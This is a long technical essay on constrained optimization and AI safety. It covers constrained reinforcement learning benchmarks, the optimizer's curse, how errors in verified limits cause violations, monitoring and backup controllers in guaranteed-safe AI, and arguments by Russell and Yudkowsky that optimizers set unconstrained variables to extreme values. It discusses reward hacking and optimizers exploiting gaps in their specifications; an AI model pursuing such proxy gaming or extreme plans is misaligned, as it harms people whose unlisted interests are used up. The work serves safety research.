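*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) combines the occupancy penalty with max-min training, which seeks the policy with the best worst case. The method must estimate how far the current occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. In small environments it counts visits to each state and action, and in larger ones it trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

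### How close trained agents come to the limit

Trained agents aren't exactly optimal, so we have to measure whether they use up a limit. Most safe reinforcement learning methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training. With the two plans, the agent always prefers the fast one if λ is below 0.8 per percentage point of harm and the slow one if λ is above 0.8, so no value of λ makes 20% the unique best choice.

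A training method that raises λ in proportion to any excess harm and lowers it in proportion to any slack will therefore alternate between the two plans. The fast plan is 4 points over the limit and the slow plan is 1 point under it, so the agent ends up using the fast plan about one time in five. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes a similar cycle in practice: λ falls once the policy satisfies the limit, the reward then dominates, and the policy may leave the safe set again. To counter this, the paper adds a second constraint during training that guides the policy towards nearby actions with lower predicted cost whenever the policy is predicted to be unsafe. The same weakness appears in theory, where Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net violation of multiplier methods over training, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

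*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements. It covers seven safe reinforcement learning methods trained on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. The cost measures things like contact with hazards or excessive speed. One method only subtracts the cost from the reward, and another, PPOSauté, mostly behaved like training without a limit. For the other five, 47 of the 60 final costs in the navigation and reaching tasks are between 23 and 27. In the four locomotion tasks, none of the 60 are in that range, and 57 are 20 or lower.

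The easiest level of three tasks illustrates several causes of the difference. PPO, a standard algorithm, ignores the limit, and P3O increases a penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit.

| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | P3O reward | P3O cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (navigation) | 36.6 | 100.4 | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| Walker Pathway (locomotion) | 8,262 | 15.0 | 9,137 | 16.2 |
| Spider Lift (locomotion) | 16.8 | 59.5 | 16.6 | 12.1 |

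In Point Goal, hazards lie between the robot and its goals, so avoiding them lowers reward and the agent uses its whole cost allowance. In Walker Pathway, even PPO stays within the limit, so the limit doesn't bind. In Spider Lift, P3O gives up almost no reward to reach a cost of 12.1. Using PPO's policy in 27% of episodes and P3O's in the rest would raise the average cost to the limit of 25 but add only about 0.05 to the reward, a gain that an exact optimizer would take but a trained agent can easily miss.

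Slack can also be a sign of poor training. At the hardest level of Spider Lift, all five methods had costs below 2 and rewards of about zero because the agents had learned nothing useful. At the hardest level of Walker Pathway, Tomilin and colleagues judged that directly trained agents were too cautious, while agents that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of the allowance. They also found that SACLag, a multiplier method that reuses old experience, settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks where PPOLag, the multiplier version of PPO, used most of the allowance and got higher rewards.

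A cost close to 25 also doesn't show that a policy is good. When Tomilin and colleagues varied PPOLag's general training settings on another navigation task, Point Push, its reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. The multiplier keeps the cost near the limit regardless of how much reward the agent earns. A poorly trained agent can therefore cause as much harm as a well-trained one while accomplishing far less.

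They also trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost rose and fell with the limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. We would expect this pattern in a linear program, because its best value is a concave function of the limit.

Other studies find costs well above the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, also with a limit of 25, and found average costs between 19 and 87. The one result below 25 came from an agent that earned about a ninth of the reward of the best agents on the same task. Different tasks and shorter training may explain part of the difference from the CRAX results. The tests also used each agent's average action instead of sampling from its policy, which could matter because a constrained optimum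 can depend on that randomness.

An average does not show how much costs vary between episodes. An agent with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in 10 others averages 10, well within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), agents trained with PPOLag on a driving task had an average cost of 36.1 against a limit of 25. About 79% of their episodes were within the limit, but 13.2% had costs more than four times the limit.

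Whether training can reduce the constraint costs of the worst episodes depends on the task. In navigation among dense hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint, and the reward collapsed before the worst 10% of episodes came within the limit. In the two locomotion tasks where the worst episodes had the highest constraint costs, several methods succeeded without a collapse in reward. One of them trained the agent with a lower limit than the one it would have to meet.

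## How common are interior optima when there are many variables and limits?

A peaked objective can easily have its best point in the interior when there are only two variables, but this becomes unlikely with hundreds, because the peak has to lie inside every limit at once.

### Clipping one variable at a time

Suppose n machines each have their own minimum and maximum output and share no pipe. The controller maximizes −Σ(x_i − t_i)² to bring each output x_i as close as possible to a target t_i. Nothing links the machines, so the controller can choose each output separately. It sets x_i to t_i if the target is within that machine's limits, and otherwise to the nearest limit. This rule, called clipping, turns the target (9,6) into (7,6) when the ranges are 0 to 7 and 0 to 8.

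The optimum is in the interior only if all n targets lie strictly within their limits. If each target does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of an interior optimum is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for 100 machines. On average, 95 of those machines meet their targets exactly and five are at a limit. The number at a limit is between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time, so the typical optimum is on the boundary but not at a corner. For a 50% chance of an interior optimum, each target would need a 99.3% chance of being within its limits.

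Correlation between the targets doesn't change the average number of active limits, which is the sum of each limit's chance of being active, but it can greatly change the chance that none are active. The table compares independent targets with targets that fall inside or outside their limits together, either in groups of ten or all at once.

| Machines | Average number of active limits | Chance of interior optimum, independent | Groups of ten | All together |
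|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.6% | 95% |

A shared cause, such as a surge in demand, gives a result between these extremes. Suppose that on nine days out of ten each of 100 targets has a 99% chance of being within its limits, and that on the tenth day a surge cuts that chance to 59%. Each target still has a 95% chance overall, but the optimum is now in the interior on about 33% of days. The number of active limits averages 1 on ordinary days and 41 on surge days. Correlation can also make interior optima rarer than they would be if the targets were independent. If exactly five targets were out of range every day, the optimum would never be in the interior.

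Clipping fails when the objective links the variables. If the two-machine objective also contains the term −(x − 9)(y − 6), the best setting in the rectangle is (7,7) instead of (7,6), because the second machine partly makes up for the first machine's shortfall. As long as the objective is strictly concave, the chance of an interior optimum is still the chance that the peak lies inside the feasible set. Shared limits, such as the pipe's, can only reduce this chance, because they add conditions the peak must meet.

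### How close to the edge an interior point can be

Even an interior optimum may have very little slack. In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so a ball with a 1% smaller radius has 0.99ⁿ times the volume. The share of the ball's volume that lies within 1% of its radius from the surface is therefore

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The share of an n-dimensional ball's volume that lies within 1% of the radius from the boundary is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 2% for a disc, 63% for n = 100 and 99.996% for n = 1,000. A random point in a high-dimensional ball is therefore almost certainly in the interior but close to the boundary. Optimizers don't choose points at random, so this doesn't predict where optima lie. But a designer who knows only that a point is in the interior knows little about how much slack it has.

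In a box, a point close to the boundary is usually close to only a few of the limits. Suppose 100 targets are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its machine's range. On average, a target is 25% of the range away from its nearest limit, but the smallest of the 100 distances averages only about 0.5%.

### Why few limits can matter at once

A convex problem may have millions of limits, but only a few can be ones whose removal changes the solution. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) uses the standard term for these limits, "support constraints".

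The term "support constraint" comes from scenario optimization, in which a designer draws many possible futures at random and looks for the best plan that satisfies the limits in all of them. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proved in 2005 that a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the designer draws. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, traces the result to Helly's theorem. By that theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets have a point in common.

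The bound follows from Helly's theorem. Let v be the best feasible value of a concave objective. The set of choices that each limit allows is convex, and so is the set of choices that score above v. No point belongs to all these sets, because no feasible choice beats v. The theorem then implies that some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. One of these must be the set of better choices, since the limits by themselves share a point, the optimum. The rest are at most d limits, and they are enough to stop any choice from beating v. Removing any other limit leaves the best value unchanged, and also the solution, provided it is unique.

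For 3x + 2y, both limits active at (7,3) are support constraints, so there are two, the maximum. Campi and Simone Garatti call such a problem fully supported. When the target is (9,6) and the pipe's limit applies, only x + y ≤ 10 is a support constraint. There are none when the peak is at (4,3).

In convex problems every support constraint is active, but *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes that an active constraint need not be a support constraint. For instance, with the redundant limit 2x + y ≤ 17 added, three limits are active at (7,3), but only x + y ≤ 10 is a support constraint. Removing either of the other two leaves the optimum at (7,3), because the one that remains is enough to keep it there. Removing both would let the controller run the first machine at 10, so limits that are unnecessary individually can be necessary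 together.

The bound also depends on convexity. Suppose the controller maximizes x subject to x ≤ 3, a ban on values above 1 and up to 2, and a second ban on values above 2 and up to 3. The best choice is x = 1. Without the first ban it would be 2, and without the second it would be 3, so this problem has at least two support constraints but only one variable. The second ban affects the optimum even though x = 1 is well clear of the values it forbids, which shows that in a nonconvex problem a limit with plenty of slack may still rule out a better choice.

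For large convex problems, the bound of d can be far too high. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) cites a study of scheduling power plants several periods ahead, which had 864 decision variables but only 3 to 5 support scenarios, the possible futures that affected the plan. Each scenario can contain many limits, so the number of active limits may have been much larger.

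### Active limits in power grids

Some of the best measurements come from power grids, because their operators repeatedly solve nearly the same problem. In this problem, called optimal power flow, the operator chooses each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost, within limits on the generators and on the flow along each line.

In *Learning for Constrained Optimization*, Misra, Roald and Ng (2018) drew random demands for 15 power grid models with 3 to 1,951 nodes and recorded which set of limits was active at each optimum. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of limits, but few occurred. When demand at each node varied with a standard deviation of 3%, 11 of the models produced ten or fewer sets. The two largest models produced three and five.

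A 240-node model, by contrast, produced 2,993 sets in 22,000 samples, and about 8% of further samples still produced a new one. Misra and colleagues suspect this results from how its builders condensed it from a larger grid. The number of sets also depends on the range of conditions. When demand varied evenly within 9% of its normal level, the count for a 73-node model rose from 19 to at least 130.

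These are counts of combinations, each of which can contain many limits. Costs in the study are linear, so in a grid with 100 generators, an optimum at a corner has at least 99 active limits besides the requirement that supply match demand. Many of these may be the minimum or maximum outputs of individual generators.

Line limits are much less often active. Roald and Molzahn (2019), in *Implied Constraint Satisfaction in Power System Optimization*, looked for line limits that could never be active, whatever the cost of generation. For each line, they computed the largest flow that the grid's limits permit with demand at each node anywhere from zero to twice its normal level. If that flow is below the line's own limit, the limit is redundant. Between 75.3% and 97.2% of the line limits were redundant, depending on the grid model. Very few generator limits were.

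Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026) made the most extensive recent count of active limits, in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* They required that all flows stay within their limits even after any single line fails, which produces up to 48 million candidate limits per grid. For each of 43 grid models with up to 9,591 nodes, they solved 200 cases with different demands, at the heaviest load the grid could serve securely, and counted the flow limits that were active in at least one case. The median was 5 and the maximum 279, with no clear relation to the grid's size. One grid with 9,591 nodes had no active flow limits, but its optimum could still lie on the boundary because the count leaves out generator limits.

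Most flow limits therefore had slack even under heavy load, but discarding them would be a mistake, since in a convex problem an inactive limit does not reduce performance. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi also trained a neural network to predict which limits would be active in a 118-node grid, and enforced only those. The resulting schedules violated at least one limit in 4.1% of test cases before a repair step. Enforcing all nine flow limits that had ever been active in training caused no violations and took about the same time.

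Changes to the grid can also activate limits that were never active before. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tested this by taking one line or generator out of service at a time:

| Grid | Configurations | Flow limits ever active in one configuration, on average | Flow limits ever active in any configuration | New configurations with an active limit not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 221 | 8.4 | 57 | 16.9% |
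| 500 nodes | 150 | 4.0 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 2,000 nodes | 120 | 7.8 | 8 | 0% |

For the last column, they set some configurations aside and checked them against the limits seen in the others. In the 118-node grid, 48 of the 57 limits were never active in 15,000 cases with the grid intact. The 2,000-node grid looks much more stable, but all 120 of its configurations were generator outages. In a separate test with 101 line outages, ten limits were active at least once, and that number was still rising slowly.

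Active limits on real grids also result in costs. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists the ten transmission limits with the highest congestion rent in its *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025). A limit's congestion rent is roughly its multiplier times the flow it permits, added up over time. From October 2024 to September 2025, the rents ranged from $52 million to $211 million per limit and totaled about $1.06 billion. ERCOT linked two of the ten limits to outages.

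### Active limits in process plants

Process engineers call a constraint active if it is economically best for the plant to run at that limit now. Skogestad (2026) argues in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that tracking these limits is usually the most important part of running a plant economically. The paper's two case studies are control designs, so they show how limits become active but not how often this happens in working plants.

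One example is a plant that separates gas from liquid downstream of a well. It has seven limits, including a minimum reservoir pressure of 170 bar and the maximum speeds of two compressors. The goal is to maximize production, and reducing the feed far enough satisfies every limit. Production therefore rises until it reaches one of these limits, and the control system automatically switches to that limit.

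The other case is a cow barn where the controller sets only the fan speed. Carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. The preferred fan speed is 50%, and Skogestad hopes that the fan will run at that speed most of the time without reaching any of the three limits. If the barn gets too warm or stuffy, the controller speeds up the fan just enough to meet the limit that needs the most air. On a very cold day, no speed may satisfy both the carbon dioxide limit and the minimum temperature, and the controller then prioritizes air quality.

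A standard model of an evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off solvent, behaves much like the barn. The controller sets the product flow, subject to two limits on that flow and two on the rate at which dissolved material leaves. In *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems* (2026), no limit is active at the normal operating point. At most one is active at any moment, because the model has only one input and a single active limit fixes it. *Advances in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control* (2026) finds that the two flow limits are never active in the range of conditions studied.

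### What a designer needs to know

Interior optima are realistic for a controller with one input and a preferred setting. In a system with hundreds of variables, some limit is usually active at the optimum, but it may be unrelated to safety, such as the minimum output of a generator that is switched off.

A designer therefore needs to know which safety limits are active and how much slack the others have. The designer has to compare the slack in each limit with the possible error in that limit, and repeat the check whenever the system changes, because an outage can use up the slack.

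## What follows if the verified limits are slightly wrong?

If a verified limit is slightly too loose, a controller operating at that limit exceeds the true limit by the full error, while a controller with more slack than the error stays within it. The danger depends first on whether the verifier's limits are sound or only estimated.

### Sound limits and estimated limits

A verified limit is sound if the true limit is at least as loose. If every limit is sound, the real safe set contains the verified one, so every certified setting is safe, including the corners. For example, if the verifier has proved that the pipe can take 10 units and it can actually take 10.4, the controller at (7,3) is 0.4 units below the true limit.

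Suppose the verified limit b exceeds the true limit by e, where e is negative if b is too low. The true limit is then b − e. A choice with slack s uses b − s, so it exceeds the true limit by e − s if e is greater than s. When the limit is active, s is zero, so any overestimate of the limit allows a violation of the same size.

If the pipe really takes only 9.5 units, e is 0.5 and the setting (7,3) exceeds the true limit by 0.5. The setting (4,3), the optimum of the peaked objective, has a slack of 3 under the verified limit and still has 2.5 under the true limit.

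The error also makes the controller appear to perform slightly better to anyone who watches only its earnings. Under the true limit, the most it could earn from 3x + 2y is 26, at (7, 2.5), but it earns 27 at (7, 3).

The effect of exceeding a limit depends on the limit. A pipe may burst at 9.6 units or only wear out sooner. Small errors tend to matter less when the limit is on a probability. In the earlier example, the agent used a fast plan 20% of the time. The plan had a 5% risk of harm, which kept the overall risk within the 1% limit. If the plan's true risk is 6%, the agent causes harm with probability 1.2%. That exceeds the limit, but the extra harm is proportional to the error.

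### The chance of breaking a limit

Two limits are active at (7,3): x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10. Assume that the errors in them are independent, that each is equally likely to be positive or negative and is never exactly zero, and that the errors don't influence which limits the controller ends up at. Each true limit is then tighter than the verifier's figure with probability 1/2. Both limits hold with probability 1/4, so the controller breaks at least one with probability 3/4. With k such limits, the chance is

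1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Errors of a thousandth of a unit cause violations as often as errors of a whole unit, so better measurement makes violations at a boundary optimum smaller but not less frequent.

At (4,3), the chance of a violation does depend on the size of the errors and the shape of their distribution. This example assumes that the errors in the three upper limits are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 are exact because a machine can't have negative output. The slack is 3 in both x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10, so each has a 0.135% chance of being violated. The slack of 5 in y ≤ 8 makes its contribution negligible. The total chance of a violation is about 0.3%, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 it would be about two in a billion.

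That last figure is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, which nobody can check with a modest amount of data. If the errors instead follow a fat-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled), the chance is 1.5% for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.2% for 0.5. The interior setting is still far safer than the corner, but by a much smaller factor.

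The next table gives the chance of at least one violation for normal errors, when a choice has the same slack in every uncertain limit:

| Uncertain limits | No slack | Slack of 1 standard deviation | Slack of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 75% | 29% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 13% |

The count should include only active limits that somebody had to measure, forecast or model. A corner in a large linear program has hundreds of active limits, but many of them only forbid negative quantities and are not uncertain. The bottom row may therefore not be the normal case, even for large programs.

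Independence is the most doubtful of the assumptions. If the verifier's pressure equations are too optimistic, they are probably too optimistic about several limits at once. For normal errors with correlation ρ, the chance of a violation at (7,3) is

3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 2/3 for ρ = 0.5 and 1/2 for ρ = 1. Shared errors thus make violations less frequent, but when one limit fails the others tend to fail with it.

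### Optima that small data errors ruined

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) used CPLEX, a commercial solver, to find the optima of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. To test the effect of small errors, they then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether each original optimum still satisfied the limits.

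In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) treated a coefficient as uncertain only if it appeared in an inequality and could not be written as a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, while one like −8.598819 probably came from a measurement or a forecast, which is rarely accurate to seven digits.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimum broke some limit by more than 50% of the limit's right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski add in *Robust Optimization* that the violation was over 100% in six of those 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst, PILOT4.

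They also examine one limit of PILOT4, number 372, which requires a sum to be at least 23.4 and is active at the optimum. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the limit's uncertain coefficients, the optimum violated it half the time, as expected for a single active limit with symmetric errors. The average violation was 125% of the right-hand side, and the worst possible was about 450%.

An error of 0.1% can grow so much because, at the optimum, the limit is met by a small difference between large terms. The one certain term is about 104,958, and the uncertain terms subtract about 104,935 from it, leaving the required 23.4. But 0.1% of the uncertain terms is about 105. Errors in coefficients thus act like an error in b whose size depends on the choice, and that error is larger when the choice balances huge quantities against each other.

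The percentages can also mislead, because they measure the violation against a right-hand side that may be tiny compared with the quantities being summed. A shortfall of 105 is 450% of 23.4 but only 0.1% of the flows that make up the sum. Whether it matters depends on what limit 372 is for. Fragility on this scale is common enough to check for, though 77 of the 90 optima passed the 50% test.

Errors in carrying out a plan do the same damage as errors in the data, because setting x_j slightly wrong has the same effect on a limit as getting x_j's coefficient slightly wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show this with an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring to keep the antenna's response between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible in the others. The best design has an unwanted response of 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in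 the weights, the unwanted response in 100 trials was between 97 and 536, and the response in the wanted directions missed its range by up to 1,338.

A truss optimized for a single load failed in a similar way. The best design used only 12 of the 81 available joints. Its compliance, a measure of how far a structure gives way, was 17 times higher under a different load just 1% as large as the intended one.

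Removing this fragility often worsens the objective only slightly. On every NETLIB problem, solutions that tolerate errors of 0.1% worsen the objective by less than 1%. Similarly, a truss with almost the same compliance under the intended load could also withstand small unintended loads.

### Why an optimizer ends up at limits that are too loose

The figure of 3/4 for the corner is based on the assumption that the errors don't affect which point the controller chooses, but they often do. Suppose only one of the two machines can run at a time, each earns 3 per unit, and each has a true limit of 7. The verifier's two estimates are 7 plus independent, symmetric errors. The controller picks the machine with the higher estimated limit and runs it at that limit.

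Only one limit is active, and it is the higher of the two estimates. That estimate is too low only if both are, which happens with probability 1/4, so the controller breaks the true limit with probability 3/4. For a machine picked at random, the probability would be 1/2. If the errors are normal, the chosen limit is too loose by 1/√π ≈ 0.56 standard deviations on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

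*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. If someone estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. The curse applies directly to the two machines, because a higher estimated limit means higher estimated earnings.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, and let c be the chosen option and m the one that is really best. Then

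V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than m, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error for one fixed option. That error is zero on average, so the average error for the chosen option is zero or more.

The effect grows with the number of options. With equal true values and independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler calculated an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that gives about 2 for 30 options. For a million options, the average overestimate would be about 4.9, so a margin of three standard deviations would usually be too small. A stronger optimizer compares more plans, which makes the same verifier's errors more of a problem.

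The average overestimate is largest when the options have equal true values. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and at two standard deviations apart it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures from 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper, which resulted from a mistake in their simulation. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the overestimate, and perfect correlation removes it, because then no option looks better than another by mistake.

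Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge. If machines of this type have true limits that vary around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have errors of the same size, then an estimate of 9 should count as 8. This removes the bias, but it isn't enough for a safety limit, because a controller running the machine at 8 would still exceed the true limit half the time. To reduce that chance to 1%, it would have to stop at about 6.4. Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions would come from, which is a fair question about a system nobody has built before.

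### Testing the limits where the optimizer goes

Engineers often learn a limit from data because no formula for it exists. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such limits are strict enough at the points an optimizer selects. They trained models of three limits and used a standard statistical method to add a safety margin to each, sized so that the padded limit is strict enough at about 90% of random inputs. Then they had an optimizer solve 1,000 problems per system with different objectives, and checked its choices in a simulator.

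| System | True limit | Choices that broke it, no margin | Choices that broke it, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | minimum benzene output | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | minimum product flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as advertised on random inputs, covering 89% to 94% of them, and did almost nothing for the points the optimizer chose.

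A second experiment, on the first two systems, separated the effect of the optimizer's selection from the effect of being close to the boundary. Coverage at the points the optimizer chose was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs and as low as 17%. In almost every run, coverage was higher at random points equally close to the boundary, by 12 to 70 percentage points. So some parts of the learned set's edge were less reliable than others, and the optimizer tended to choose points there. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a fixed point inside the true limit, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

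They also prove that coverage at random points does not bound the risk at the chosen point. In their example, u and v lie between 0 and 1 and the true limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned limit ignores u and only requires v ≤ 1. A margin of 0.9 tightens this to v ≤ 0.1, which is enough to ensure the true limit holds for the 90% of points with u ≤ 0.9. Maximizing both u and v then gives u = 1, v = 0.1, which breaks the true limit, while maximizing v and minimizing u gives u = 0, v = 0.1, which is safe. The risk can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, depending only on how often each objective comes up.

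They propose testing the optimizer's own choices. They ran it on 300 new objectives and certified a margin only if at most 19 choices broke the true limit, which supports a claim that the risk of a violation is below 12%. On further objectives, none of the 22 certified margins they checked had a violation rate above 5%, and all eight rejected ones had rates above 12%. However, the method requires a way to check whether each tested choice breaks the true limit, and the certificate covers only objectives like those in the test. It therefore suits a reactor with a good simulator better than an AI system whose worst failures are too dangerous to test.

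A sound proof covers every member of the set, so an optimizer can't find an exception, however many options it compares. A statistical margin holds for most members, but an optimizer can disproportionately select the ones where it fails.

### Where the errors enter in guaranteed-safe AI

A proof is sound only relative to its world model, so an error in that model could carry over to the certified set. To guard against this, the framework of Dalrymple, Skalse and others requires the world model to cover all effects that matter for the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them, which means allowing for everything the real system might do and possibly more.

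If engineers know only that the pipe's capacity is between 9.5 and 10.5, the model should include every capacity in that range. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of them, so it certifies x + y ≤ 9.5. The best setting for 3x + 2y moves to (7, 2.5), which is on the boundary of a set that is safe as long as the range is right. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. The model has to list things a person might do, without needing to predict which they will do, and the verifier checks the system against each of them.

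Setting each limit at the cautious end of its estimated range is the right approach, because it turns estimated limits into sound ones. The limits are then only as reliable as the ranges. If the engineers took 9.5 from the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, there is about a 2.5% chance that the pipe is weaker than that. This may be acceptable for one limit. With ten active limits, each from its own independent interval, the chance that at least one is too loose is about 22%.

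Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to account for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the pipe's capacity is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.2, and the specification allows a failure probability of 0.1%. The verifier would then certify a total of at most 9.38. Uncertainty in the model thus creates slack automatically, though the amount depends on the assumed distribution.

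The specification is harder to protect. Overapproximating the pressure doesn't help if pressure is the wrong thing to limit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that Goodhart's law applies to measurable stand-ins for harm, as it does to proxy rewards, so the specification may have to be very accurate when the system is a strong optimizer. One of their suggestions is a conservative specification, which is stricter than necessary for safety. This helps if a rule is slightly too lax, but not if there is a harm the rule doesn't cover.

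The last kind of error arises in deployment, after the proof is finished. A valve may open 1% too far, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Monitoring works better with slack. If the true limit is 9.5 and the controller goes straight to 10, a pipe may burst before monitoring detects a problem, whereas at a total of 7 an unexpectedly high pressure reading would still leave time to react.

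It may also matter which part of the model is wrong. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated planner that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying inside a workspace. The planner became too cautious when its estimates of the distance to each limit were noisy or poorly trained. It broke each limit several times when those distances were exact but its model of its own motion had an 80% speed error. The test used one small environment, five random seeds and a very large motion error, so it doesn't establish which kind of error is worse in general. It does show that a planner with exact limits can still break them if it mispredicts where its actions will take it.

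## Can a plan in the interior still be extreme or unsafe?

Slack protects a plan against small errors in the limits a verifier has modelled, but not against a harm that no limit covers. A plan can be well inside the verified safe set and still use up something that nobody thought to list.

### Russell's claim about unconstrained variables

The best-known argument for expecting extreme plans comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short comment on Lanier's (2014) *The Myth Of AI*. Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that doesn't match human values. If the objective depends on only some of the variables, Russell wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those remaining variables.

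A small model shows what the claim needs. Suppose a plant and a stream share 10 units of water. The plant uses x, the stream keeps z, and the objective is x alone. Since x + z ≤ 10, the best choice is x = 10, which leaves the stream dry. The KKT conditions give the reason. The gradient of the objective is

(1, 0) = 1·(1, 1) + 1·(0, −1),

so the limit z ≥ 0 has a multiplier of 1, although the objective doesn't contain z.

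Other links between x and z give other results. In each row below, neither variable can be negative and the objective is still x:

| Limits | Best x | z at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| x + z ≤ 10 | 10 | 0 |
| x ≤ 10, z ≤ 10 | 10 | anything from 0 to 10 |
| x + z ≤ 10, x ≤ 7 | 7 | anything from 0 to 3 |
| x ≤ z, z ≤ 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x ≤ 10 − (z − 4)² | 10 | 4 |

With no link, z is undetermined, but a solver that returns corners would still set it to 0 or 10. In the third row, x reaches its own limit before z is used up. In the fourth, z is an input to the plant, such as fuel, so it goes to its maximum. In the last, z could be a temperature with an ideal value in the middle of its range.

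The claim therefore holds when more x always requires less z, or always requires more, and this trade-off still limits x at the optimum. Time, money, energy and space link most things that people want, so "often" seems fair for a system that uses a large share of these resources. It is less convincing for a small system that reaches its own limits first.

### Slack in every verified limit

The same trade-off can affect a plan in the interior of a verified set. Suppose the controller again has to bring the two machines to (4,3), but now loses a point for each minute that the start-up takes. Drawing w units of cooling water from a stream that carries 12 shortens the start-up from 30 minutes to 30 − 2w. The objective is

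−(x − 4)² − (y − 3)² − (30 − 2w).

The best plan is (4,3) with w = 12. It has slack in all five limits, but it leaves no water in the stream. The verifier's certificate is still correct because the specification covers only the pressure in the pipe, which is low. More slack in the pipe would not help, since w would still be 12 with a target of (3,2).

The plan is inside the five-sided figure, but it lies on the boundary once w is added as a third coordinate. If the specification leaves out the stream but the world model includes it, engineers can still find the problem by checking what the plan does to every variable in the model. This check won't reveal the problem if the model also leaves out the stream.

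### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, last edited in 2016) builds partly on Russell's observation. It proposes that, for most objectives people might write down or teach, an advanced agent's best-scoring plan is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. "Edge" here means an outcome that looks extreme to people, which need not be on the boundary of a verified set.

For example, Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that an agent could score highest by filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The number of faces times the size of each can't exceed the material available, so maximizing the number means making each face as small as possible. This is the same trade-off as the one between the plant and the stream, but with a product in place of a sum.

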